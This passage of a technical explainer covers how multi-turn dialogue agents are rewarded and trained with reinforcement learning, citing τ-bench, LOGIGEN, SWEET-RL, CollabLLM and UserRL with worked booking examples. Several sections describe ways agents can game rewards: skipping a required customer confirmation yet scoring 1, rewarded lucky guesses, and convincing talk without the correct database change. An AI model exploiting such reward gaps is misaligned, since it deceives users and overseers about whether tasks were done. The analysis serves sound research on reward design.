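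These rewards and penalties determine how many turns the best agent takes before presenting its list. On the largest database, with 3,523 films, one trained agent presented its list after 2.9 turns on average and succeeded 62% of the time. Another averaged 3.7 turns, succeeded 68% of the time, and earned more reward (0.62 compared with 0.53). With a larger turn penalty, the faster agent could have earned more.

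The reward does not depend on how the agent arrived at its list. An agent that happens to include the right film among five random ones scores as well as one that worked out the answer, or better if it used fewer turns. This hardly matters in a film search, since a random list from even the smallest database, which has 277 films, would contain the right one less than 2% of the time. It matters more in our fifteen-combination example, where a blind booking succeeds one time in fifteen. The turn penalty is also the same for every turn, so a rude or repeated question lowers the reward by 0.1, just as a courteous new one does.

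### Comparing the database with the target

An agent that changes orders or bookings leaves a record in a database, which a program can inspect. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues compute the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}\in\{0,1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the user contain all the information the task requires.

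For example, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and make an exchange, but the shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so she would settle for whichever saves more money. The return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The hidden annotation therefore lists one change to the database, a return of the bottle with the refund to a particular credit card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle and mentions both amounts scores 1 × 1 = 1. If it returns the bottle but mentions only the refund, it scores 1 × 0 = 0. If it mentions both amounts but makes the exchange, it scores 0 × 1 = 0. Looking up orders doesn't affect the score, because it doesn't change the database.

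Comparing the whole database catches unwanted changes as well as missing ones. If the agent also cancels another of Mei's orders, it scores 0. But an action that the database doesn't record, such as telling Mei another customer's address, doesn't affect the score.

The check on the agent's words is crude because it only tests whether the two amounts appear in the text. An agent passes even if it swaps the amounts and tells Mei the exchange would save more, but fails if it rounds them to the nearest dollar. Yao and colleagues point out a more serious gap. The shop's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation, but an agent that returns the bottle without asking for it can still score 1. They therefore say that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

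An exact comparison also requires a single right outcome. Our diner would accept any cheap restaurant in the north, so if three of them have a table, there are three acceptable final databases. The designer must either add details to the goal until only one restaurant fits, which makes the user unusually particular, or write a check that tests the constraints directly.

Some benchmarks check more than the final database. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox, which scores intermediate and final milestones and lists forbidden events. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, each task specifies the changes that should happen, the collateral changes that must not happen, and requirements for the dialogue. Mei's confirmation could be one of those requirements. The drawback is that someone has to think of and write down the requirements for each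 task.

### Partial credit along the way

A single 0 or 1 at the end of a long conversation gives training little to work with. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, also measure progress after each step. They count the rows that differ between two states of the database, $s_a$ and $s_b$, adding up over all its tables $T$:

$$\text{DIFF}(s_a,s_b)=\sum_{T}\big|\,\text{rows}(T,s_a)\,\triangle\,\text{rows}(T,s_b)\,\big|$$

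The triangle stands for the rows that appear in one state but not the other. The count leaves out technical fields such as timestamps and automatic ID numbers. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance from the starting database to the target, the *proximity score* after step $t$ is

$$P_t = 1-\frac{\min\big(\text{DIFF}(s_t,s_{\text{target}}),\,\Delta_0\big)}{\Delta_0+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward for the step is the change in proximity, $r_t=P_t-P_{t-1}$. If the agent attempts something that breaks the business's rules, the database rejects it and the reward is a fixed penalty, $-\lambda_{\text{err}}$.

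Suppose our diner's booking requires a new row in the bookings table, a new reminder message, and a change to the record of table 7 from free to taken. The changed record counts twice, because its old version appears only in the starting database and its new version only in the target. The target is therefore four rows away:

| The agent's step | Rows that differ | Proximity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
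| (start) | 4 | 0 | |
| Asks about the area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the booking | 3 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Marks table 7 as taken | 1 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Marks table 8 as taken by mistake | 3 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Marks table 8 as free again | 1 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Adds the reminder | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |

The rewards add up to 1, as they would if the agent had never touched table 8, because the repair regains the reward lost through the mistake. Adding them up therefore wouldn't discourage the detour. In training, Zeng and colleagues use only the negative step rewards, as an extra penalty on the turn that received them, alongside a score for the whole conversation. They give no bonus for progress because an action can bring the database closer to the target without being the best one available.

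Because the formula takes a minimum, it misses some mistakes. If the agent marks table 8 as taken before doing anything else, the distance grows from four rows to six, but the formula caps it at four, so the proximity stays at 0 and the mistake isn't penalized. If the agent never corrects it, the final check would still catch it, since the conversation counts as a success only if no rows differ at the end.

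Row counts also only roughly reflect what matters to the user. Marking the table earns twice as much as adding the booking, yet a diner with a reserved table and no booking in their name has less than half of what they wanted. Giving the diner the phone number earns nothing because it doesn't change the database. Asking about the area earns nothing either, although without the answer the agent could have booked the right restaurant only by luck.

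Zeng and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3, first by imitation on about 3,000 conversations and then with RL. RL raised the larger model's score on τ²-bench from 62.7% to 79.5% and the smaller model's from 53.5% to 71.8%. However, imitation on 20,000 successful conversations, without RL, brought the scores to 77.5% and 72.1%. Training with the reward clearly improves the models, but these results don't show that it improves them much more than imitating a large set of good examples.

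### Scores from a judge or from the simulated user

Courtesy and clear explanations leave no rows in a database. To reward them, a designer can have a language model read the conversation together with the user's intent and act as a judge. In a simple version, the judge goes through a list of $K$ requirements and the reward is the share that the agent met:

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k(g,\tau),\qquad c_k\in\{0,1\}$$

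For the diner, the list might be a cheap restaurant in the north, a table for four tonight, the phone number, and good manners. An agent that provides the first three but is curt would earn 0.75.

The judge needs the intent as well as the transcript. If the simulated diner forgets to mention price and the agent books somewhere expensive, the transcript alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. The judge also needs the record of tool calls, because "I've booked your table" reads the same whether or not the agent booked it. Zeng and colleagues warn that judges' scores are noisy, and that an agent may learn to hold convincing conversations without reliably making the right change to the database.

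Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, do without a separate judge and have the simulated user rate the agent. Before each new message, their simulator writes a private assessment of the agent's last reply. It contains a first-person thought, a verdict on whether the agent followed the instructions, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. The agent's reward is the average rating $\rho_t$ over the conversation:

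$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

In one of their examples, a user who wants help with a browser extension rates three replies 2, 1 and 5, for an average of 2.67. An agent whose three replies were each rated 3 would get a higher reward, even if the user never got the extension to work.

The simulator needed example ratings to learn how to rate replies, but the chat logs that Naous and colleagues used had none. So they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what each user was thinking at almost 239,000 points in real conversations with ChatGPT, then trained smaller Gemma 3 models to produce those assessments along with the users' messages. The simulator's ratings therefore imitate Gemini's guesses about what users were thinking. On separate conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings still had a correlation of 0.38 with theirs, compared with 0.24 for an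 ordinary assistant model of the same size prompted to play the user.

They then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with different simulators and rewards, and tested it on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks that each have a checklist. The table shows how many checklist items the trained assistant satisfied and how much computation the training took.

| Simulated user (4 billion parameters) | Source of reward | Checklist items met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
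|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | | 28.8% | |
| Prompted to play a user | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted to play a user | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Trained on users' messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Trained with private assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Trained with private assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

All the set-ups helped, and the differences between them are small. The last two rows are 0.4 points apart, while repeated runs of the same trained assistant varied by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The saving in computation is much clearer, because the judge was a 14-billion-parameter model that had to read every turn. A smaller judge wasn't a good alternative, since early experiments with a 3-billion-parameter one brought little improvement.

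For hidden-goal training, this test has two weaknesses. It uses only one response per task, so it doesn't show whether the assistant got better at finding out, over several turns, what a user wants. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the checklists after supplying the assessments that the simulator learned from, so some of the gain could come from learning what Gemini scores highly.

The ratings also miss anything a user couldn't notice. Naous and colleagues deliberately limited the simulator's thoughts to what a real user could observe, which makes it more realistic. But a diner who hears that the table is booked may then give a 5 whether or not there is a booking. A database check would catch the missing booking but miss an insult. *One Success Isn't Reliability* combines the two approaches in two of its five domains, scoring agents on both the database and written rubrics.

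### Rewarding what the agent finds out

If an agent asks all the right questions but then makes a mistake in the booking, a database check gives it a reward of 0, the same as an agent that asked nothing. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for the questions, based on how much the user's reply changed what the agent did next.

After the agent acts at turn $t$, it receives some feedback $o_t$, such as a user's reply or a tool's result. It then takes its next action, which consists of $L$ pieces of text, or tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_L$. The training software computes the probability $p_k$ that the policy gives each token $y_k$ when the feedback is in its input. It then replaces the feedback with the sentence "No information found" and computes the token's probability again, as $q_k$. The reward is the average difference in log-probability:

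$$r_t^{\text{info}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(\log p_k-\log q_k\big)$$

Suppose our agent asks about the area, the diner says "the north", and the agent makes a search call ten tokens long in which only the token "north" depends on the reply. The agent gives that token a probability of 0.9 with the reply in its history and 0.2 without it, since all five areas are then equally likely. The reward for the question is $(\log 0.9-\log 0.2)/10\approx 0.15$. If the agent asks something pointless and would have made the same search anyway, the reward is 0.

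Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without earning some of this reward. If there are $M$ equally likely goals and the agent picks the right one with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected total must be at least

$$\log M-h(\delta)-\delta\log(M-1)$$

where $h(\delta)=-\delta\log\delta-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. With our fifteen combinations, certain success requires log 15 ≈ 2.71, which is the sum of log 5 ≈ 1.61 for the area and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for the price. A 90% success rate requires 2.12, and a blind guess that is right one time in fifteen requires nothing. The bound applies to the sum over an action's tokens, while the training reward takes their average, so the comparable figure for the diner's answer is 1.50.

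Unlike the other rewards, this one doesn't use the hidden goal. It measures whether the reply changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent understood the reply. If the agent takes "the north" to mean the south and searches there, it still earns the reward. Kong and colleagues therefore combine this reward with the task's own reward, and give this reward more weight when repeated attempts at a task all have the same outcome.

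Their experiments show that both rewards are necessary. Qwen2.5-7B trained with both averaged 0.455 across 13 measures from three collections of interactive tasks, up from 0.267 before training. With the information reward alone, it averaged 0.312. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.481 with both rewards and 0.319 with the information reward alone, slightly below its untrained score of 0.326.

Kong and colleagues found that, among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were questions about specific details the task required. Another 12% were generic open questions, which might be expected to earn a high reward because they prompt long answers. The length of the reply correlated only weakly with the reward (0.16). When they removed the rule that adjusts the information reward's weight, generic questions became much more common.

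### When nobody has written the goal down

Real customers have no written goal to check the outcome against. Researchers can get around this by giving people written tasks. The participants in *Lost in Simulation* worked from τ-bench's instructions, so the benchmark's usual check could score their conversations too. But people with no personal interest in a task often stray from it, 20% of the time or more according to a 2015 paper by Su and colleagues.

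*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a participant's task is to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system recommends a suitable place and gives the phone number when asked, and the participant says goodbye without mentioning the address. The conversation failed according to the written task, but the participant considered it a success because the system answered every question.

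The Cambridge group earlier trained only on conversations where the written task and the user's opinion agreed. That wastes data and still requires a written task. Relying on users' opinions alone doesn't work well either, because participants answer carelessly and real customers may not answer at all.

In 2015 Su and colleagues tried estimating success instead. They trained a neural network on simulated conversations, labeled by the check, to predict from the course of a dialogue whether it had succeeded. After training on 18,000 conversations, the network classified more than 93% of simulated test conversations correctly. The researchers then used its predictions as the reward when training dialogue policies with paid participants. Participants rated 89.5% of conversations with the resulting policies as successful, compared with 84.9% for policies whose reward came from the written tasks.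 The network could replace the written goal because simulated users mention everything they want. If a person leaves a wish unstated, the network can only assess whether the system delivered what the person asked for.

The 2016 system didn't need a simulator. While the dialogue policy was training, the system learned to predict whether the user would judge the dialogue a success, using a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. If the predicted chance of success was clearly high or clearly low, the system used the prediction as the reward. Otherwise it asked the user, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" For most of the training, it asked when the predicted chance was between 15% and 85%.

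Over three training runs totalling 2,550 conversations, the system asked the user only 454 times. In the later part of training, users rated 90.9% of its conversations as successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every user and treated each answer as correct. The researchers think their model did better because it accounted for careless answers.

In the 2,096 conversations where the system relied on its prediction, the prediction matched the user's verdict 95% of the time. Users called 90% of those conversations successful, so always predicting success would have been right 90% of the time. The model correctly identified nearly all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures, so the agent received the full reward for success in roughly 98 conversations that users considered failures.

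## How does a finished conversation change the agent's behaviour?

When a rollout ends, the training software uses the transcript and the reward to make a small change to the agent's parameters $\theta$.

An agent built on a language model writes one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The resulting string is either a message to the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the agent may make several more before it writes to the user again. If an action $a_t$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, then

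$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_t,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

To make the agent ask about the area more often, training has to raise the probabilities of the tokens that make up such a question.

The transcript also contains tokens that the agent didn't write, such as the diner's "the north", although they affect everything it writes afterwards. Zeng and colleagues therefore *mask* user messages and tool results, which means leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a frozen simulated user, does the same. Without the mask, every successful conversation would also train the agent to write the user's lines and make up search results.

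Earlier agents had far fewer options. Kwan and colleagues note that most picked from a fixed set of dialogue acts, such as request(area). In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a film-booking agent with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each act. The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it performs that act now and acts well afterwards. The agent performs the act with the highest Q-value. After each turn, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available on the next turn.

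With simulated users, this agent booked the right film 91% of the time, compared with 41% for hand-written rules. When the researchers introduced errors into the agent's understanding of the user at a rate of 20%, it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 12% for the rules. The trained agent had learned to double-check details, which made its conversations slightly longer.

A language model can't compare all its possible replies this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Most current methods instead adjust the probabilities of the tokens the agent used, based on how the conversation turned out.

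### From a reward to a change in the parameters

For a single goal $g$, the expected reward is the sum over all possible conversations of each one's probability times its reward, $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau\mid g)R(g,\tau)$. Training needs the gradient of this sum, which is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises it fastest. The reward of a given conversation doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

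$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau\mid g)\,R(g,\tau)$$

Nobody can list every conversation, but calculus offers a way round this. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the sum becomes an average over conversations that the agent actually has:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(g,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid g)\big]$$

The probability of a conversation is a product of the user's probabilities and the agent's, so its logarithm is a sum. The user's terms don't contain $\theta$, and their gradient is zero. That leaves

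$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(g,\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. It explains why masking is mathematically correct, and the software can apply it without calculating how likely the user was to say something. So a stack of dialogue acts, a language model or a person can play the user without any change to the formula.

In practice, the software samples some conversations and raises the log-probability of each agent token in proportion to the reward, usually after subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from it. The baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the agent's choices, because probabilities add up to 1 and pushing them all up equally has no effect. The difference $R-b$ estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the conversation went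 than expected. The update makes conversations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the agent opens by asking about the area 20% of the time and books blindly the other 80%. In the fifteen-combination example, these openings lead to success one time in three and one time in fifteen. If a single parameter $z$ sets the probability of asking to $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average gradient is

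$$0.2\times0.8\times\Big(\frac13-\frac1{15}\Big)\approx0.043$$

After a step of size 1, the agent asks 20.7% of the time. The software then samples new conversations from the updated agent and repeats the process. A real model has billions of parameters, and each step uses a limited sample of conversations, so a single step can easily make the agent worse.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

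A good baseline has to allow for the difficulty of the task. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, called a *critic*, to predict how much reward will follow from each point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which needs no critic. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the software compares each attempt with the others:

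$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\eta}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. All the attempts share one hidden goal, so their rewards differ only because of what the agent did and how the simulated user happened to respond.

The software then gives $A_i$ to every token the agent wrote in rollout $i$, of which there are $N_i$. Leaving out one term, GRPO maximizes

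$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ is a token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the conversation took place. Clipping limits how far training on one batch can shift these probabilities. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good rollout that started with a probability of 0.50 gets no further push after it reaches 0.60. The objective has no penalty for drifting away from a reference model because Zeng and colleagues set that term to zero.

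Here is a group of four attempts to book a cheap table in the north for tonight:

| What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about area and price, then booked correctly | 1 | +1 |
| Asked about area and price, then booked the wrong evening | 0 | −1 |
| Asked nothing and booked in the south | 0 | −1 |
| Asked nothing and happened to book a cheap place in the north | 1 | +1 |

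The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each successful conversation gets an advantage of +1 and each failed one gets −1. The agent that booked the wrong evening had asked two good questions, and training makes those questions less likely along with the mistake. It also makes the lucky guess more likely. Asking questions led to one success and one failure, and so did guessing, so training on this group doesn't teach the agent whether to ask.

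Useful questions, errors and later repairs in a conversation all get the same advantage, which is a *credit-assignment problem*. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* calls this signal "temporally flat". The errors in credit largely average out because agents that ask succeed more often than agents that guess, but this takes many groups of conversations.

Averaging doesn't help if the agent can't yet use the answers. If it books the wrong evening almost every time, asking earns no more reward than guessing, and with a turn penalty it would earn less. In the policy gradient, a question's value depends on what the agent currently does next, even though a more competent agent might do something better.

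With GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a task if all the attempts in a group succeed or all of them fail, because every advantage is then zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks where nearly every attempt has the same result. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed. On a hard task, that one success may well be a lucky guess.

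### Penalizing harmful steps

One remedy is to compare actions taken at the same point in a conversation. The software could save the conversation after the diner says "the north", try several next moves, and see which leads to the best results. To do this at every turn, it would have to branch again from each resulting conversation. With eight options per turn, ten turns would produce over a billion branches. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, rejects full branching for this reason. It also cautions against critics, because their errors can accumulate over a long conversation.

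A cheaper option is to add a separate reward for each turn. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a version called MT-GRPO, in which turn $k$ of rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}A^{I}_{i,l}+A^{O}_i$$

$A^O_i$ is the usual advantage for the outcome, and $A^I_{i,l}$ compares the reward for turn $l$ with the rewards that the other attempts earned on their turn $l$. Each turn gets credit for its own reward and later ones, but not earlier ones. The comparison is rough, because on the third turn the agent may still be asking about price in one attempt but already booking in another.

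The simulated user can supply rewards for individual turns. In *EIBench* (2026), where agents talk to upset people, the simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and a turn is rewarded for improving it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* bases extra reward on the user's next reaction. *MIMESIS* uses the simulator's private thoughts to write coaching notes on individual replies.

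Zeng and colleagues take the rewards from the database instead. Their *turn-aware GRPO* adds the negative step rewards described earlier to the advantage:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\min(r_t,0)$$

In the earlier booking example, mistakenly marking table 8 as taken had a step reward of −0.50. If the agent later fixes the mistake and succeeds in a group where half the attempts fail, the faulty step's advantage drops from +1 to +0.5. Training still makes the mistake more likely, but by less. If seven of the eight attempts in a group succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38, and the faulty step's advantage is −0.12. If all eight succeed, the faulty step's advantage is −0.5, so the agent can learn from a group that would provide no training signal under ordinary GRPO.

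A good question in a failed conversation has a step reward of 0, so the formula leaves its advantage at −1.

Zeng and colleagues trained models with both versions. With turn-aware GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model learned faster, reached a higher reward and did better on τ²-bench. The 32-billion-parameter model improved too, but by less. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at identifying on their own which steps mattered.

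### A critic that sees the hidden solution

A critic can more easily recognize a good question, and give credit for it, if it is told what the user wants. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic the answer but withholds it from the agent. The paper tests this on ColBench, its own set of collaborative tasks. In the programming tasks, the agent gets a short description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to find out the details and write it. A language model plays the human collaborator. It can see the reference code and explains it in words when the agent asks. The agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

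The critic learns from pairs of finished conversations about the same function, one of which, $\tau^+$, earned a higher reward than the other, $\tau^-$. It gives each turn a score $A_\phi$, and training makes the scores in the better conversation add up to more, by minimizing

$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\sum_{t}A_\phi(h_t^+,a_t^+,g)-\beta\sum_{t}A_\phi(h_t^-,a_t^-,g)\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $g$ includes the reference code. No one labels individual turns. But turns that often appear in better conversations, such as questions about details that the code depends on, gradually get higher scores.

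The critic is itself a language model, and a turn's score measures how much more likely the critic finds it than an untrained copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, does:

$$A_\phi(h_t,a_t,g)=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_k\mid h_t,y_{<k},g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid h_t,y_{<k},g)}$$

Once the critic is ready, the agent proposes 16 replies at each turn of the recorded conversations. The critic ranks them, and the software picks one from the top half and one from the bottom half. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the agent to prefer the higher-ranked reply. The agent sees only the conversation. This stage needs no simulated user.

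Zhou and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and 15,000 recorded conversations:

| Training | Functions that passed all ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| Critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

Training with a critic that had no access to the reference code produced a worse agent than training without a critic, so most of the benefit seems to come from access to the code. When the score was no longer divided by the length of the reply, the agent wrote shorter and shorter replies and its success rate fell to 3.6%. An ordinary language model used to judge individual turns often scored replies more on length and format than on usefulness, even when it had the reference code.

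A critic that knows the user's goal could reward lucky guesses. If the diner wants to eat in the north, the critic would rate an immediate search there highly, but it would rate the same search poorly if the diner wanted the south. Since the agent can't tell these cases apart, the high and low ratings should largely cancel over many goals, but only if the training goals are varied enough.

ColBench is unusually well suited to this method because every task has a complete reference solution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real collaborators may have only a general idea of what they want. A language model also played the human in the test, so the results don't measure how well the agent questions real people.

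### Playing the conversation forward

A reply's value can also be estimated by continuing the conversation from it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define the *multiturn-aware reward* of a reply as the average score of the conversations that could follow:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t\mid h_t,g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}\,\sim\,P(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)}\big[R(g,\;h_t,a_t,\text{future})\big]$$

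The software samples a few of these futures by letting the agent and a simulated user carry on talking. The score combines success at the task with a penalty for long conversations and a judge's rating of how interactive the agent was. Different replies to the same history can then be compared directly. *MICA* considers this kind of branching impractical, but Wu and colleagues make it practical by simulating only $w$ turns ahead. Even so, with two candidate replies at each of ten turns and three two-turn futures for each reply, one conversation requires 120 extra exchanges.

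In one case, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code immediately, assuming that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. The other asks about such details first. A judge of helpfulness rated the code higher. A check of whether each reply solved the task gave both zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question, because the user's answers led to a correct function within a few turns.

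Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document writing, coding and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They compared it with the same model untrained and with a version whose prompt told it to ask questions:

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

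These gains are modest. The judge's interactivity rating for documents rose much more, from 62 for the prompted version to 92 for the trained one, but training had directly rewarded interactivity. In a separate experiment on documents, looking two turns ahead worked better than scoring only the immediate reply and was a good compromise between quality and compute.

The trained agent also asked more questions outside its training tasks. Wu and colleagues took a version trained on coding and tested it with questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%, so part of the increase was a greater tendency to ask whether or not the question was ambiguous.

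They then had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. The prompted version took longer than either, and participants complained that it kept asking the same questions. One person also complained that the trained model had asked for information they had already given. The study is stronger evidence than another simulation, although people writing a blog post with an assistant have a much less definite goal than someone booking a restaurant table for tonight.

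### How much does finer credit help?

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared several ways of dividing credit in the same training system. They built eight environments where a simulated user has something to reveal, such as travel preferences, the thing it is thinking of in a guessing game, or a τ-bench task. Each environment rewards the agent's progress during the conversation. The researchers trained on five environments and tested on all eight.

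In the simplest method, each turn gets only its own reward. Training with this method collapsed because most turns earn no reward. In the guessing game, for example, a good question narrows down the possibilities, but the agent gets a reward only when it names the answer.

The other methods differ in how they divide credit between turns and how they score the whole conversation. The score can be a plain sum of the rewards or a discounted one, in which early rewards count more. The table shows average test scores for two sizes of Qwen3:

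| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equal | Early rewards count more | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Based on the rewards that follow it | Early rewards count more | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Own reward, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1 | Early rewards count more | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Changing the score for the whole conversation raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Both more elaborate ways of dividing credit between turns did worse than treating all turns equally. Discounting may help partly because it breaks ties between successful attempts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a booking on the fourth turn scores 0.73 and one on the eighth scores 0.48, so the agent can still learn from a group of attempts that all succeed.

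Nearly half of the test tasks are about travel, so results on those tasks strongly affect these averages. On the τ-bench tasks, which are closest to customer service, the smaller model did better with the discounted score (20% compared with 13%), but the larger one did slightly better with the plain sum (21% compared with 18%).

These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues. The methods Qian and colleagues tried use simple formulas that can't distinguish a perceptive question from an irrelevant one if neither earns a reward. The critic in SWEET-RL could distinguish them because it had the solution. Qian and colleagues conclude that dividing credit between turns will need better signals, probably designed for each type of task.

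### Why training starts with imitation

An agent that rarely succeeds learns almost as little from a terminal reward as one that never does. If it completes a task 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts is $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%. The other 92% of groups contain only failures and are useless to GRPO. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. An agent that starts out too weak therefore wastes nearly all its conversations, and it may never improve enough to learn from more of them.

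Imitation before RL, known as a *warm start*, gets around this. In the roughly 3,000 conversations that Zeng and colleagues used for it, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, played the agent. The researchers kept only conversations that left the database in exactly the right state. RL then ran for 1,000 steps. The τ²-bench scores of Qwen3-8B rose after both stages:

| | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Overall |
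|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 30.8% |
| After the warm start | 59.1% | 44.0% | 59.1% | 53.5% |
| After RL | 79.5% | 54.7% | 81.3% | 71.8% |

The larger Qwen3-32B started at 40.7%. In both models, the warm start accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with RL scored 5 points higher on retail tasks and 7 points lower on airline tasks than the same-size model trained only by imitation on all 20,000 conversations.

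These scores don't show how RL would have done without a warm start, but Qian and colleagues made that comparison. Their warm start used conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Models trained without it started lower and stopped improving early, while those trained with it kept improving.

Nearly all of these improvements were measured with simulated users. Zeng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user in the warm-start conversations, during RL and in the final test, so an agent that had only learned how that model phrases its requests would also score well. Qian and colleagues saw signs of this effect. They normally trained with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested with GPT-4o. Scores generally rose when they used GPT-4o for training too, and they think the match between training and test is a likely reason.

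People also played the user in two of the games. In the guessing game, both models succeeded 78% of the time with people, compared with 61% and 56% when GPT-4o played the user. But people made the game easier because they treated it as a joint effort and gave hints, while GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe".

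## When does the trained agent ask, and when does it guess?

Most of the training methods described so far reward a question only through its effect on the final score. An agent therefore learns to ask when asking leads to a higher score than guessing, on average, across its training conversations.

Suppose a diner's goal has three yes/no features. The restaurant is cheap or expensive, it is in the north or the south, and the booking is for tonight or tomorrow. All eight combinations are equally likely. A correct booking earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each question about a feature costs $c$. An agent that asks $k$ questions and then guesses among the remaining goals earns, on average,

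$$V_k=\frac{2^k}{8}-kc$$

| Questions asked | Chance of a correct booking | Reward if c = 0.1 | Reward if c = 0.2 | Reward if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
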